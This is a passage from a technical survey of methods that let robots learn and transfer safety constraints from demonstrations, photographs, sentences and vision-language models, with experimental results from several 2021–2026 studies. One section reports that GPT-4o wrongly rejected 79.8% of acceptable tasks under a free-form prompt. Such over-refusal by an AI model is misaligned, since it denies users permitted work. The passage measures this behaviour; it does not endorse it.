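### Learning penalties for colours

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) presents MESC-IRL, a method that learns a weighted sum of this kind. They test it on 9-by-9 grids where some cells are blue or green. Each move has 92 features: 81 for the position, 8 for the direction and 3 for the colour, counting "no colour" as one. The robot loses 4 points for a straight move and 50 for violating a constraint, and gains 10 for reaching the goal. One move in ten fails and sends the robot in a random direction.

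The program is given the task reward and learns a penalty to subtract from it. It compares how often each feature occurs under its current policy and in the demonstrations, then raises the penalty weights of the features that occur more often under the policy.

A small example shows why this favours shared properties over single places. Suppose the policy enters each of three blue cells 0.3 times more per run than the demonstrators do. One update with a step size of 1 raises the weight of each position by 0.3 and the weight of "blue" by 0.9. The penalty for entering one of these cells is now 1.2, but on a new map a blue cell will carry only the 0.9 for its colour. The other 0.3 stays at each old position, where there may no longer be anything to avoid.

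To test transfer, Glazier and colleagues first had the program learn penalties from 50 demonstrations on one grid. They then changed the start, the goal, the coloured cells and the forbidden positions, and supplied 50 new demonstrations. Across 50 repetitions, a program that started with the old penalties learned faster, earned more reward and matched the new demonstrations more closely than one that started from scratch.

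This shows that old penalties provide a useful head start, but not that they would have been safe without demonstrations from the target. The penalties also adjust the reward rather than limit total cost, so larger rewards in a new task could outweigh them. When Glazier and colleagues tested how accurately the method recovers constraints, they counted the constraints it wrongly added but not those it missed. They argue that missed constraints are a misleading measure because demonstrations provide little evidence about places that no reasonable route crosses. On a new map, however, a reasonable route may cross a colour that the program never learned to avoid.

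### Learning a limit on slope

A hard constraint can also apply to a feature. In one experiment in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, a simulated robot that steers like a car has to cross hilly ground, and it slips where the slope is 0.05 or more. The program divides the possible slopes, from 0 to 0.15, into steps of 0.005 instead of dividing the map into cells. It labels each step as safe or unsafe using the shortcuts that the demonstrator declined. It recovered the limit of 0.05 exactly from a single demonstration.

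One demonstration can be enough because a route over hills passes through many different slopes. If the demonstrator avoids a shortcut over a steep patch, that is evidence about every other patch with the same slope. Learning a constraint over positions would take a separate demonstration for each patch.

The same labels would apply on any other terrain with an elevation map if slope alone determines whether the robot slips. Chou, Berenson and Ozay supplied the slope as a feature in advance and did not describe a test on a second terrain. Adding another feature, such as the wetness of the ground, would greatly increase the number of combinations to label, which reaches 27,000 for three features with 30 steps each. The researchers consider this poor scaling the largest shortcoming of their method.

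### New bodies and rewards with the same coordinate

Anwar and colleagues transferred a constraint from a four-legged robot to a point-shaped robot and to a four-legged robot with two legs disabled. How much these tests show depends on the constraint, which required the original robot to keep its x coordinate at or above −3. The robot's reward grew with its distance from the starting point, and moving backward was easier than moving forward, so without the constraint it had a reason to go below −3.

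The point-shaped robot was instead rewarded for moving counterclockwise around a circle with a radius of 10. About 40% of that circle lies in the forbidden region, so the constraint seriously restricted the new task.

Both transfers relied on the x coordinate having the same meaning for every robot and on the forbidden region staying in the same place. For the point-shaped robot, the constraint used only position. Anwar and colleagues justify the approach by noting that many constraints belong to the environment and apply equally to every agent, as a speed limit applies to every vehicle. The tests are therefore evidence of transfer to new bodies and rewards, but not to new layouts. If someone moved the boundary from x = −3 to x = 5, the learned constraint would still forbid the old region.

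A shared coordinate was not enough for success, however, since the over-conservative constraints from the two simpler methods failed on the same robots. The four-legged robot with disabled legs has the same inputs as the original but a different gait. Under a constraint that linked safety to the original gait, the damaged robot's normal movements would count as violations. Anwar and colleagues' own method succeeded, which suggests that its constraint depended mainly on position.

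### New goals among the same obstacles

A constraint over a single coordinate is also unusually simple. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, point out that earlier methods for continuous constraints were mostly tested on limits of this kind, and performed relatively poorly on curved boundaries. Their own method learns regions of irregular shape:

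1. Run the current policy and keep the trajectories that earn more reward than the demonstrations.
2. Mark the states on these trajectories that are farther than a chosen distance from every demonstrated state as forbidden.
3. Train a neural network to distinguish the forbidden states from the demonstrated ones, then update the policy and repeat.

In the transfer test, a robot arm had to reach a target without going close to or over four cups. The constraint used only the position of the arm's end. When the researchers changed the start and goal but left the cups in place, a new policy under the old constraint still avoided the cups. They report no success rate for this test. If the cups had moved, the arm would have avoided their old positions and could have hit a cup.

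The learned region may also be too large for some new goals. In a related task with tall cylinders, the version of the method used in the transfer test marked 99.9% of the forbidden space, but only 42% of the space it marked was forbidden. Its policy broke the constraint on just 0.15% of steps. The extra marked space does little harm as long as the goals are in open space, but it could make a goal close to a cylinder unreachable.

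The method lets the user choose which features the network receives. In another experiment, Peng and Billard gave it only the arm's velocity, and it learned the user's speed limit, which was lower than the motors allowed. The resulting policy broke the limit on 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for Anwar and colleagues' method. The speed limit does not depend on where the cups are, so it should still apply in a new layout, although they did not test this. To make the obstacle constraint transfer too, the user could replace the arm's absolute position with its position relative to the nearest cup. The robot would then have to detect the cups, and pretrained vision models can supply such features.

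### Asking people to teach a missing feature

Designers often cannot list every relevant feature in advance. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) lets a person teach a robot features one at a time. To teach "close to the laptop", the person places the robot's hand above the laptop and then moves it away, so that the feature's value falls steadily along the path, called a feature trace. Every earlier point on the trace should have at least as high a value as every later one, so a trace with 31 points provides 465 comparisons for training a neural network. For most features, the person does not have to give any numbers.

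The robot can also detect that a feature is missing. When a person pushes its arm to correct it, the program estimates how well the known features explain the push. If the fit is poor, the program prompts the person for traces of a new feature instead of adjusting the weights on the known features.

Bobu and colleagues taught six features to a real robot arm, and most of them closely matched the true ones. In one test, they placed the laptop where it had not been during training. The program received the positions of all objects as inputs, so it could learn a relation between the hand and the laptop instead of a fixed place. Teaching this feature took 40 traces, compared with 20 for most of the others. In a simulated study, 12 volunteers with technical backgrounds taught three features with 10 traces each. Their features had much smaller errors than untrained ones and were not significantly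 worse than those taught by experts.

The method learns rewards, not safety constraints, so a large enough reward elsewhere could still lead the robot to carry a cup of coffee over the laptop. A program could instead use the taught feature in a cost function with a limit, but nobody tested that here. Teaching a feature that represents danger is also difficult in practice, because a trace starts where the feature is strongest, in the most dangerous state. The person would have to teach it in a simulator or make the scene harmless first, for instance by emptying the cup.

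### Learning features without naming them

Another approach is to learn a suitable representation with a neural network. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for matching examples and different outputs for others. It trains one network for the dynamics and another for the goal. The dynamics network learns to give similar outputs for two situations with the same dynamics but different goals, as long as both come from the same phase of the task. The goal network does the same for situations with the same goal but different dynamics.

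The program can then combine dynamics and a goal that it has seen separately but never together. On four simulated robots, the policies achieved 93% to 97% of the expert's reward in these new combinations. Using one network for both reduced the reward sharply, for example from 93% to 27% of the expert's on a four-legged robot.

These results required 20% of the states in one expert trajectory from the target environment. The table shows how the simulated two-legged robot's performance fell when less of this data was available.

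| Share of the target trajectory's states supplied | Share of the expert's reward |
|---|---|
| 20% | 95% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 5% | 27% |
| None | 4% |

The method also needs labels for the dynamics, goal and phase of each situation, and the separation is incomplete. A small classifier could still identify the goal from the dynamics network's output 44% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. ConTraIRL learns rewards and was not tested on safety constraints. A learned representation is also harder to inspect than a named feature. Someone who reads "slope below 0.05" can judge whether it makes sense on a new hill, but not whether a list of network outputs does.

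### Contacts as building blocks

In *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Li and Brock (2026) describe manipulation tasks in terms of physical contact. They use "constraint" to mean something that guides a movement, such as a surface, a hinge or a sliding joint, rather than something the robot must avoid. Their program turns a demonstration into a sequence of such contacts and discards the exact path. For example, it stores "turn the part until it passes the pin" instead of "turn the part by 90 degrees".

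The program used one demonstration on an orange puzzle and some exploratory movements by the robot to solve two puzzles with different internal shapes in all 20 trials. A method that replayed an adapted path solved the orange puzzle in 9 of 10 trials but never solved the other two.

The robot failed in all 20 trials with a new door lock, because the lock looked different and was taller than the original, and the sequence of contacts did not represent these differences. The robot could detect the failure because the key did not drop into the hole when expected. One human correction raised the number of successes to 15 out of 20, and a second raised it to 20.

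These are reusable skills, not learned safety constraints. The closest thing to a safety constraint in this system is a limit on contact force, usually 5 newtons, which Li and Brock set by hand. But a safety constraint could also refer to events, as these skills do. For example, "stop pushing when the drawer reaches its end" works for drawers of any length, unlike "stop after 30 cm".

### How to recognise a bad set of features

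When a feature is missing, the program cannot distinguish some situations that the demonstrator treats differently. Drivers might accept a gap of 2 seconds on dry roads but refuse it on ice. If the program measures only the gap, no threshold fits both. A method that requires every demonstration to be consistent may find no solution, while a more tolerant one will fit some demonstrations poorly. The poor fit that prompts Bobu and colleagues' robot to ask for help is a similar symptom.

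This warning appears only if the missing feature varies in the source. If all the recordings come from dry roads, the constraint fits them perfectly, and the first sign of trouble is a collision or near miss in the target at a gap the program classifies as safe.

A constraint based on a feature that only happened to accompany the danger in the source causes both unnecessary caution and violations in the new environment, even if its fit in the source was excellent. Suppose all the lava on the source map is red, and the program learns to avoid red ground. In a building with red carpets and dark, cooled lava, the robot avoids the carpet but walks onto the lava.

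Comparing several training runs can sometimes reveal, before the transfer, that the data don't determine which feature the constraint depends on. If "red" and "lava" always occur together, only the sum of their weights affects the fit, so runs may divide that sum differently while fitting the data equally well. A demonstration that includes a red carpet would show which feature matters. Such correlations also occur in practice. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to train features on the positions and orientations of the robot's parts together, which they attributed to spurious correlations, and they had to use one or the other.

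The program may also have the right feature but use a single threshold where the threshold should depend on the context. Peng and Billard give the example of a person who wants a robot to keep different distances from glass and metal obstacles. With a single threshold between the two distances, the robot comes too close to glass and stays needlessly far from metal. If the method treats every demonstrated distance as safe, the threshold drops to the smallest distance anyone kept from metal, and the only remaining error is that the robot comes too close to glass.

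Adding the context as another term in the weighted sum may not solve this. A separate penalty for glass adds the same amount to every state near glass, whatever the distance, instead of increasing the distance the robot has to keep. The sum needs a feature that combines material and distance, such as "within 30 cm of glass". The designer then has to know which combinations matter, or collect enough demonstrations near both materials for a neural network to learn them.

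## Taking constraints from images and language

A learned constraint can depend only on features the robot can measure. If the designer never supplied a feature for moka pots, training cannot teach the arm to avoid them. Neural networks pretrained on large collections of images and text can help because they recognise most objects that a person can name or photograph, so a constraint can refer to objects that nobody labelled in the source environment.

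These systems combine up to three kinds of input. Camera images show where things are, and language specifies which of them matter. Proprioception measures the positions of the robot's own joints and gripper, which the camera may not show. A program needs all three to keep the robot's elbow from hitting a wine bottle mentioned in an instruction. The usual conditions for transferring a feature still apply, so the network has to recognise the bottle in both the source and target environments.

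In some systems, a person supplies the constraint as a picture or a sentence, and a trained safety filter enforces it. In others, a vision-language model proposes the constraint from an image of the new scene.

### Written constraints in HazardWorld

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, by Yang, Hu and colleagues, introduced HazardWorld, an early benchmark for written constraints, in 2021. Online workers wrote 984 constraints for a grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot. Some limit how often the agent may cross lava, and others set a minimum distance from water. A third group depends on the order of events, such as a ban on water after the agent has walked on grass.

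Their program keeps the constraint separate from the task. One network, the interpreter, takes the sentence and the agent's surroundings, marks the forbidden cells and predicts how many visits the sentence allows. A second network chooses the actions. For a new task, Yang and colleagues kept the interpreter and retrained only the second network, without access to the true penalties. In the grid world, for example, a key that had been worth 3 points was now worth −3. The program earned up to 11 times as much reward as the comparison methods and committed up to 1.8 times fewer violations.

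The test sentences reworded constraints about lava, water and grass that the interpreter had already learned. The experiment therefore shows transfer to new wordings and rewards, but not to new kinds of object.

### A photograph of the state to avoid

Some constraints are easier to show than to describe. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user give the filter a photograph of an unwanted state, such as a table with chocolates in a corner that should stay clear.

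AnySafe relies on a world model, which is a neural network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers and predicts how the list changes after an action. The filter then works as follows:

1. Encode the user's photograph and the current image.
2. Measure how similar the two encodings are.
3. Count the current state as a failure if the similarity exceeds a threshold.
4. Predict the highest similarity the robot will reach even if it tries its best to stay away. If the planned action pushes this prediction over the threshold, replace the action.

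Because of the last step, the filter avoids both the photographed state and an estimate of its backward reachable tube.

The second step is hard because two photographs of the same table share the arm, the tabletop and the lighting, even if the chocolates are in opposite corners. The world model encodes all of this, but the user cares only about the chocolates. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a small additional network, the projector, on pairs of images with known object positions. The farther an object's position in one image is from its position in the other, the less similar the projector's outputs are.

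They tested this on a simulated car that had to stay away from the position shown in a photograph. The filter told safe states from unsafe ones with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) of 94% with the projector and 76% without it. The learned evasive policy kept the car safe from 92.4% of the starting states with the projector and 83.6% without it. A filter trained for a single fixed area kept the car safe from 90.8%, so in this test the flexibility did not make the car less safe.

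The projector is useful only for measuring similarity. It discards the car's heading, which the filter needs to predict where the car will go. When Agrawal and colleagues gave the filter only the projector's outputs, the share of safe runs fell to 50.4%.

The user controls the size of the forbidden area by labelling pairs of images as similar or not. A statistical method called conformal prediction then sets the threshold, without retraining, so that at least a chosen share of similar pairs, such as 90%, count as failures. With labels based on radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m. The guarantee covers the similarity measure but not the prediction in step 4, which can still be wrong.

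A person steered a brush on a real robot arm to sweep chocolates across a table while AnySafe filtered the movements. The chocolates were closer to the photographed area than the threshold allowed in fewer than 2% of the recorded states. The researchers also trained three filters, each for one fixed area. When they photographed a spot between two of these areas, AnySafe identified it as unsafe, but none of the fixed filters did.

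That spot was new to the fixed filters but not necessarily to AnySafe, which treats every image in the world model's training data as a possible constraint. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the user's photograph shows a situation covered by this data. The projector also limits which constraints a photograph can express. Its labels concern positions, so a photograph of melted chocolate would forbid the chocolate's location but not melting.

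### A sentence as the constraint

A constraint stated in language, such as "avoid the wine bottle", applies wherever the bottle stands. The simplest approach is to add the constraint to the instructions of a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions directly into robot movements, but this can fail. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) instructed one such model, π0.5, not to hit or grasp any object, but it still tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way. They therefore give the constraint to a separate filter.

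The filter receives images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera, the sentence, and eight numbers describing the gripper's position and orientation. The vision-language part of π0.5 processes them together, because separate encodings could lose the connections between them, such as how the wrist camera's view fits into the wider scene. It produces 968 lists of numbers, which the program averages into a single list z. For the tasks with obstacles, the safety value is based on a margin h:

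h = distance from the arm to the nearest named object − minimum distance

Q(z, a) ≈ smallest h the arm will reach if it takes action a now and then avoids the object as well as it can

The arm carries out the planned action a if Q is high enough. Otherwise the filter samples other actions and picks the one closest to a among those with a high enough Q. During training, the simulator supplies h, since it has the exact position of every object.

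Tabbara and colleagues tested one filter per task in simulation. In the grabbing and wiping tasks, the arm had to avoid one or two of three objects: a milk box, a wine bottle and a black book. In the stacking task, the sentence named the block to grasp next. The task controller did not use the sentence, and in the stacking task it always started with the wrong block. The table shows averages over 50 scenes.

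| Result | No filter | Filter with exact positions | Filter with images and words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grabbing: collisions | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Grabbing: task completed | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping: collisions | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping: dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Three blocks: correct order | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| Three blocks: stack completed | 0% | 48% | 52% |
| Four blocks: correct order | 0% | 94% | 64% |
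| Four blocks: stack completed | 0% | 14% | 0% |

The filter reduced violations everywhere, but a collision rate of 46% is far too high for a safety system. The problem remained even with perfect information about the objects, so recognition errors are only part of the cause. When two obstacles stood close together, the filter sometimes steered the arm away from one and into the other. Much of the lost task performance came from the controller, which followed a fixed plan and kept pushing towards the obstacle while the filter held it back.

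A filter could also reduce collisions by avoiding every object. To check for this, Tabbara and colleagues placed two objects in each scene and named one of them in the constraint. In separate runs, they steered the arm towards the named object and towards the harmless one. They repeated the test with a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box, none of which had appeared in the filter's training.

| Contact with | Training objects | New objects |
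|---|---|---|
| Grabbing: named object | 26% | 52% |
| Grabbing: harmless object | 74% | 60% |
| Wiping: named object | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping: harmless object | 56% | 70% |

With the training objects, the grabbing filter clearly followed the sentence. With new objects, the difference between harmless and named objects shrank from 48 percentage points to 8. The wiping filter's difference was smaller to begin with, and most of it remained, but the filter intervened less overall and so allowed more collisions.

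Stacking transferred better. With two blocks in new colours, the arm still followed the correct order in 82% of the scenes with three blocks, but in scenes with four blocks the figure fell from 64% to 44%. Further tests with three blocks showed that the filter relies on both colour and shape. It achieved 72% when the two blocks were cylinders in new colours, 64% when the sentence wrongly called these cylinders cubes, and 62% when a cylinder and a cube had the same colour, so that only shape could identify the target.

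If a constraint names something that is not in the scene, as with the wrong word "cube", the designer has to decide whether the filter should apply it to the closest match or stop the robot. Tabbara and colleagues' filter applied it to the closest match in most cases, which is helpful if the user chose the wrong word but risky if the camera has missed the real object.

The filter's main version is also too slow for a real robot. Encoding the inputs takes about 42 milliseconds, and choosing among the sampled alternatives raises the total to about 220 milliseconds, while the control loop allows only 50. In the tests, the simulator waited for the filter to finish. Executing the evasive policy's action directly takes 43 milliseconds and was about as safe in most tests, but this version completed fewer stacks when it relied on images.

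### Vision-language models as failure detectors

A simulator can't provide exact distances for every constraint. No simple formula captures "don't destabilise the pile", for example, so it would be useful if a vision-language model could label the failures in the training images. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven models on 500 images from simulated tasks. Half of the images showed a violation of a given constraint.

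| Model | Failures recognised | Safe images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest overall accuracy, at 75.8%, but missed nearly half the failures. Short sequences of ten images did not help, and no model recognised more than 37.6% of the failures in them. Many models also did poorly on simpler questions that safety depends on. Only Gemini identified the object closest to the gripper more than 53% of the time.

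A filter trained on such labels would learn to permit many violations. The test did not include GPT-6, which did well in a later study at the related task of predicting hazards from an image. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other, because predicting that a cup could spill on a laptop requires general knowledge, while recognising that a gripper is touching a bottle requires precise vision.

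### From a wet floor sign to a speed limit

In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) present CORE, a system that receives only general instructions to behave safely, so a person doesn't have to name the danger. A vision-language model expresses the constraints for the current scene as predicates, each combining an object with one of four spatial relations.

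| Relation | Area in the image | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ON | the surface itself | ON(floor) |
| NEAR | the object itself | NEAR(desk) |
| AROUND | the object and its surroundings | AROUND(wet floor sign) |
| BETWEEN | the convex hull of the objects | BETWEEN(traffic cones) |

Suppose a robot enters a corridor with a wet floor sign. CORE turns the camera image into a limit on its movement in these steps:

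1. The vision-language model lists ON(floor) as safe and AROUND(wet floor sign) as unsafe, with a written justification.
2. A segmentation model, which finds the outlines of named objects, marks the pixels of the floor and the sign. The program enlarges the sign's outline and subtracts it from the floor.
3. Depth measurements project the remaining pixels onto a map with cells 20 cm wide.
4. The program counts how often each cell has appeared safe or unsafe. With 4 safe and 6 unsafe observations, a cell has a safety estimate of 40%. It is therefore off limits, because the threshold is 50%.
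5. A barrier function h measures the robot's distance to the edge of the safe area. The filter requires dh/dt ≥ −0.25h, so a robot heading straight for the edge may move at no more than 0.25h metres per second.

The limit is 0.5 m/s at 2 m from the edge, 0.1 m/s at 40 cm, and zero at the edge, so the robot stays off the wet floor. The calculation assumes that the robot can change its speed immediately, which a fast or heavy vehicle cannot do.

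Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In half of the 60 runs, they sent the robot towards a danger that ordinary obstacle avoidance would not detect, such as an area behind a row of cones. The other half required no intervention.

| Method | Unsafe runs handled correctly | Safe runs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CORE | 93.3% | 96.6% |
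| Correct constraints supplied by the researchers | 96.6% | 100% |
| Rules written by a language model in advance | 16.6% | 93.3% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 0% | 100% |

The low score for rules written in advance shows how much the image contributes. Without the image, the language model could only produce generic rules, such as avoiding hazard signs, which rarely matched the scene.

On a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE handled 86.6% of 30 runs correctly. In simulation, wrong constraints had caused more failures than wrong grounding, but on the real robot most failures came from misplaced constraints and undetected objects. The real depth camera was noisier, which can put a correct constraint in the wrong place on the map.

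The time taken to infer constraints also matters. In a separate test on 100 images, the vision-language model that CORE uses gave the correct safe predicates in 91% of cases and the correct unsafe ones in 85%, but took an average of 4.1 seconds per image. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers about 2 m in that time. In the simulated failures caused by a wrong constraint, the model eventually identified the danger, but too late.

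Ravichandran and colleagues also derive a guarantee that at least 90% of trajectories will be safe. The guarantee relies on each new image giving the model another chance to notice a hazard. If the model detected a hazard 85% of the time and its errors were independent, the chance of missing it three times in a row would be 0.15³, or about 0.3%. But a sign that is hard to see in one image is usually hard to see in the next. The proof therefore assumes a lower detection rate and reserves a third of the permitted risk for scenes where detection fails completely.

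The detection rate comes from the test on 100 images from Ravichandran and colleagues' own experimental environments. The 90% would hold in a different kind of building only if the model detected dangers equally well there, which would take new tests to confirm.

### Hazards that depend on what the robot is holding

CORE's constraints depend on the scene but not on the task. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) criticise this because many hazards involve two objects. For example, the space above a laptop is dangerous for a cup of coffee but not for a toy cube.

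Their system gives a vision-language model the task and one image with depth measurements. The model first decides whether to reject the task, as it should if asked to put a fork in a toaster. If it accepts the task, it lists the hazards by calling predefined functions. For "move the coffee cup next to the laptop", the result is (cup, laptop, spill hazard, avoid above). Besides "above", the possible relations are "below", "inside", "between" and "collision".

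The program then finds both objects in the image and turns the laptop into a cloud of points in space. For "avoid above", it extends these points upwards into a pillar of fixed height. Smoothing the points gives a density ρ(x) at every position x, from which the program calculates

Γ(x) = 1 + ln(ρ_ref / ρ(x)) / κ

Here ρ_ref is the density at the surface of the hazard, and κ sets how far the hazard's influence extends. Γ is 1 at the surface, higher outside and lower inside. With κ = 1, Γ is about 1.7 where the density is half of ρ_ref and about 0.3 where it is twice ρ_ref. The cup is larger than a point, so the program calculates Γ at the corners, face centres and centre of a box around it. An obstacle-avoidance module uses the lowest value to steer the whole cup around the pillar.

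Sosa Guzmán and colleagues simulated three tasks with avoidable hazards, using ten arrangements of the objects and three runs for each. The table shows how often the robot finished without entering the hazardous region.

| Task | With image | With text description of the scene | With task only | Obstacle avoidance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cup next to a laptop | 60.0% | 6.7% | 46.7% | 10.0% |
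| Opening a drawer near a plant | 80.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving a dripping raw steak | 57.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The system also rejected all 96 instructions it should have rejected and none of the 183 it should have accepted. When given a text description instead of the image, it wrongly rejected 54 of those 183. In five runs of each task on a real arm, it moved the cup safely every time and the steak safely four times. With obstacle avoidance alone, the arm moved each object safely once in five runs.

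These experiments used GPT-4o, an older model, to keep costs down. A comparison of seven models suggests that the predefined functions do not always help. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Hazards missed, free-form prompt | Hazards missed, functions | Tasks wrongly rejected, free-form prompt | Tasks wrongly rejected, functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 7.5% | 79.8% | 0% |
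| GPT-6 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3% | 10.8% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 23.6% | 10.9% | 0.8% |

The functions made GPT-4o useful rather than overcautious. But four of the seven models, including the three newer ones in the table, missed more hazards with the functions than with an ordinary prompt. Anyone who replaces the model should therefore retest the prompt and the functions.

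The system takes its image before the robot starts to move. If a person pushes the laptop aside during the task, the pillar stays where it was, and the cup may pass over the laptop. A constraint stored as coordinates fails in the same way, but over a longer timescale.

### Choosing from a stored list of rules

Constraints are hard to review in advance if they are invented for each scene. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead keep a list of written rules, 93 in their main test, and select those that apply to the current task and scene.

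Choosing the rules whose text most resembles a description of the situation can select rules that don't apply and miss ones that do. "Keep liquids away from electronics" closely resembles the task "carry the empty cup past the computer", although there is no liquid to spill. "Keep the path clear" may apply to the same task, despite sharing hardly any words with it.

Wu and colleagues train a small model on scenes in which people have marked the applicable rules. The model converts each rule into a list of numbers x, and converts the task and scene into weights w and an offset b. A rule applies if w·x + b is above zero. Because w and b depend on the task and scene, the same rule can apply in one situation and not in another.

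They trained the model on 50 tabletop scenes and tested it on 150 combinations of task and scene, using 50 new scenes. The comparison method returned the same number of rules, chosen by similarity.

| Method | Applicable rules found | Selected rules that applied | Exactly the right set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained selection | 37.5% | 40.2% | 2.7% |
| Similarity | 24.3% | 26.1% | 0% |

The trained model was better, but it still missed more than 60% of the applicable rules and selected exactly the right set in only 4 of the 150 cases.

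A second component, a vision-language model called the Safety Inspector, is meant to catch these errors. It examines the finished plan and either passes it or corrects the set of rules, after which the planner tries again. After three failures, the system calls a person. In 390 tests on 30 new scenes, the best inspector judged 97.7% of the plans correctly and supplied 98.1% of the missing rules. Its complete correction matched the expected one in 67.1% of the failed plans. Most of the protection therefore comes from the inspector, not the selection.

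The system also uses the inspector's corrections to add new rules to the list. The researchers tested this on five successive groups of ten scenes. The share of plans that passed both the inspector and a human review was 30%, 40%, 20%, 20% and 50%. With only ten scenes per group, these figures do not show a reliable improvement.

### Unnamed hazards and misplaced objects

A filter that depends on a named constraint doesn't protect against other dangers. If the user forgets to mention the plates, the filter will let the robot break them. In Tabbara and colleagues' tests, touching an unnamed object counted as a success. Inferring the constraint from the scene can protect against dangers the user didn't name, but it misses some hazards and imposes some unwanted prohibitions.

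Both approaches can ground constraints incorrectly. Tabbara and colleagues' filter had difficulty when the arm and an obstacle overlapped in the fixed camera's image, because it could not distinguish contact from one being behind the other. CORE sometimes placed phantom obstacles on its map, which blocked a safe route.

CORE's errors are easier to trace than the language-conditioned filter's. An engineer can read CORE's predicates and check the map to find out whether the rule or its location was wrong, while the filter produces only a number for each action. But the filter can update this number many times per second and has learned to account for future outcomes, whereas CORE may need several seconds to detect a new danger.

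### Instructions with "or"

Even when a program has identified and located the right objects, it can lose the meaning of an instruction when converting the instruction into a region. If a robot has to put a cup near the red plate or the blue plate, the correct positions form two separate regions. A program that represents them with a single box around both may aim for the box's centre, which is near neither plate.

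Zhang, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *CompCPZ*, prove that no connected region can avoid this. Suppose the correct positions form k separate parts, each at least η away from the others. Any region that contains all the parts but consists of fewer than k pieces must include a point at least η/2 from every correct position. The reasoning is short:

1. With fewer pieces than parts, at least one piece of the region touches two parts.
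2. Moving through this piece from one part to another, the nearest part changes, so at some point the first part and the nearest other part are equally far away.
3. The two parts are at least η apart, so this point is at least η/2 from both.

If the plates' regions are 40 cm apart, for example, the box includes a point at least 20 cm from any correct position.

The program CompCPZ breaks the instruction into simple conditions and builds a region for each. It then combines the regions, using their overlap for "and", their union for "or" and the remaining space for "not". The chance of an error in the combined region is at most the sum of each region's chance of error.

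Zhang and colleagues compared CompCPZ with a single box on 18 kinds of simulated tabletop task. In 1,918 runs, one method reached a correct position and the other did not. CompCPZ was the successful method in 1,900 of these. A real four-legged robot reached a correct position in all 12 runs with CompCPZ and in none of 12 with the single box. In one scenario, the instruction excluded a rug, but the single box led the robot onto it all three times.

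The method needs accurate object positions. In simulation, it always succeeded with typical position errors of 10 mm, but its success rate fell to 87% at 20 mm and collapsed by 50 mm. Two standard detectors had errors of more than 120 mm, so the researchers trained a detector for this environment.

These experiments are about goals, but the proof also applies to safety constraints. Suppose a delivery robot may use either of two pavements. A single connected region that contains both also permits part of the road between them. If the two areas are forbidden instead, a single region around them is over-conservative because it also forbids the passage between them. CORE's map can mark separate areas, so it generally avoids this problem. However, its BETWEEN relation would close the gap between two rows of cones if the program treated the rows as one group.

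### Learned constraints and general knowledge

All of these systems can transfer a constraint to a new scene, but none learns it from people who follow it. They differ in who supplies the constraint and what the training data contribute.

| System | Source of the constraint | Learned from data for the task | Supplied by pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnySafe | User's photograph | World model, similarity and safety value | Image encoding on the real arm |
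| Filter of Tabbara and colleagues | User's sentence | Safety value | Joint encoding of images, words and body position |
| CORE | Vision-language model | Detection rate for the guarantee | Constraint and object outlines |
| Risk fields of Sosa Guzmán and colleagues | Vision-language model | Nothing | Constraint and object outlines |
| System of Wu and colleagues | Stored list, extended by the inspector | Selection of rules and adaptation of the inspector | Scene description and plan |

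The moka pot was new to Tabbara and colleagues' filter, but the pretrained encoder had probably processed many images of moka pots. Transfer might be less successful for an object that is also new to the encoder, such as a custom-built laboratory instrument.

General knowledge and demonstrations also cover different constraints. A vision-language model can associate a wet floor sign with danger even if no demonstrator encountered one. It cannot infer from an image that the nurses on a particular ward keep trolleys out of one corridor at night because patients sleep behind thin walls, but recordings of the nurses' routes could reveal that constraint.

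The two sources could complement each other. A program could infer from demonstrations which objects people avoid, describe the result in words and pass that description to a language-conditioned filter. Demonstrations could also correct a vision-language model whose constraints are too strict. If careful people regularly carry closed bottles over a laptop, a ban on doing so is probably wrong. None of these studies tested such a combination, and it would bring back the problem of spurious features, since the program would have to determine whether the demonstrators were avoiding "the red mug", "mugs" or "hot drinks".

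## Writing the constraint in temporal logic

Some constraints depend on the order of events, so no limit on single states can express them. Suppose a household robot must not enter the kitchen until someone has turned the stove off. On Monday, someone turns the stove off at 9:00 and back on at 10:00, and the robot enters at 11:00. On Tuesday, the stove is on all morning, and the robot enters at 11:00. The state and the action at 11:00 are the same on both days, but the robot breaks the rule only on Tuesday. A cost function over states and actions would have to penalise both entries or neither.

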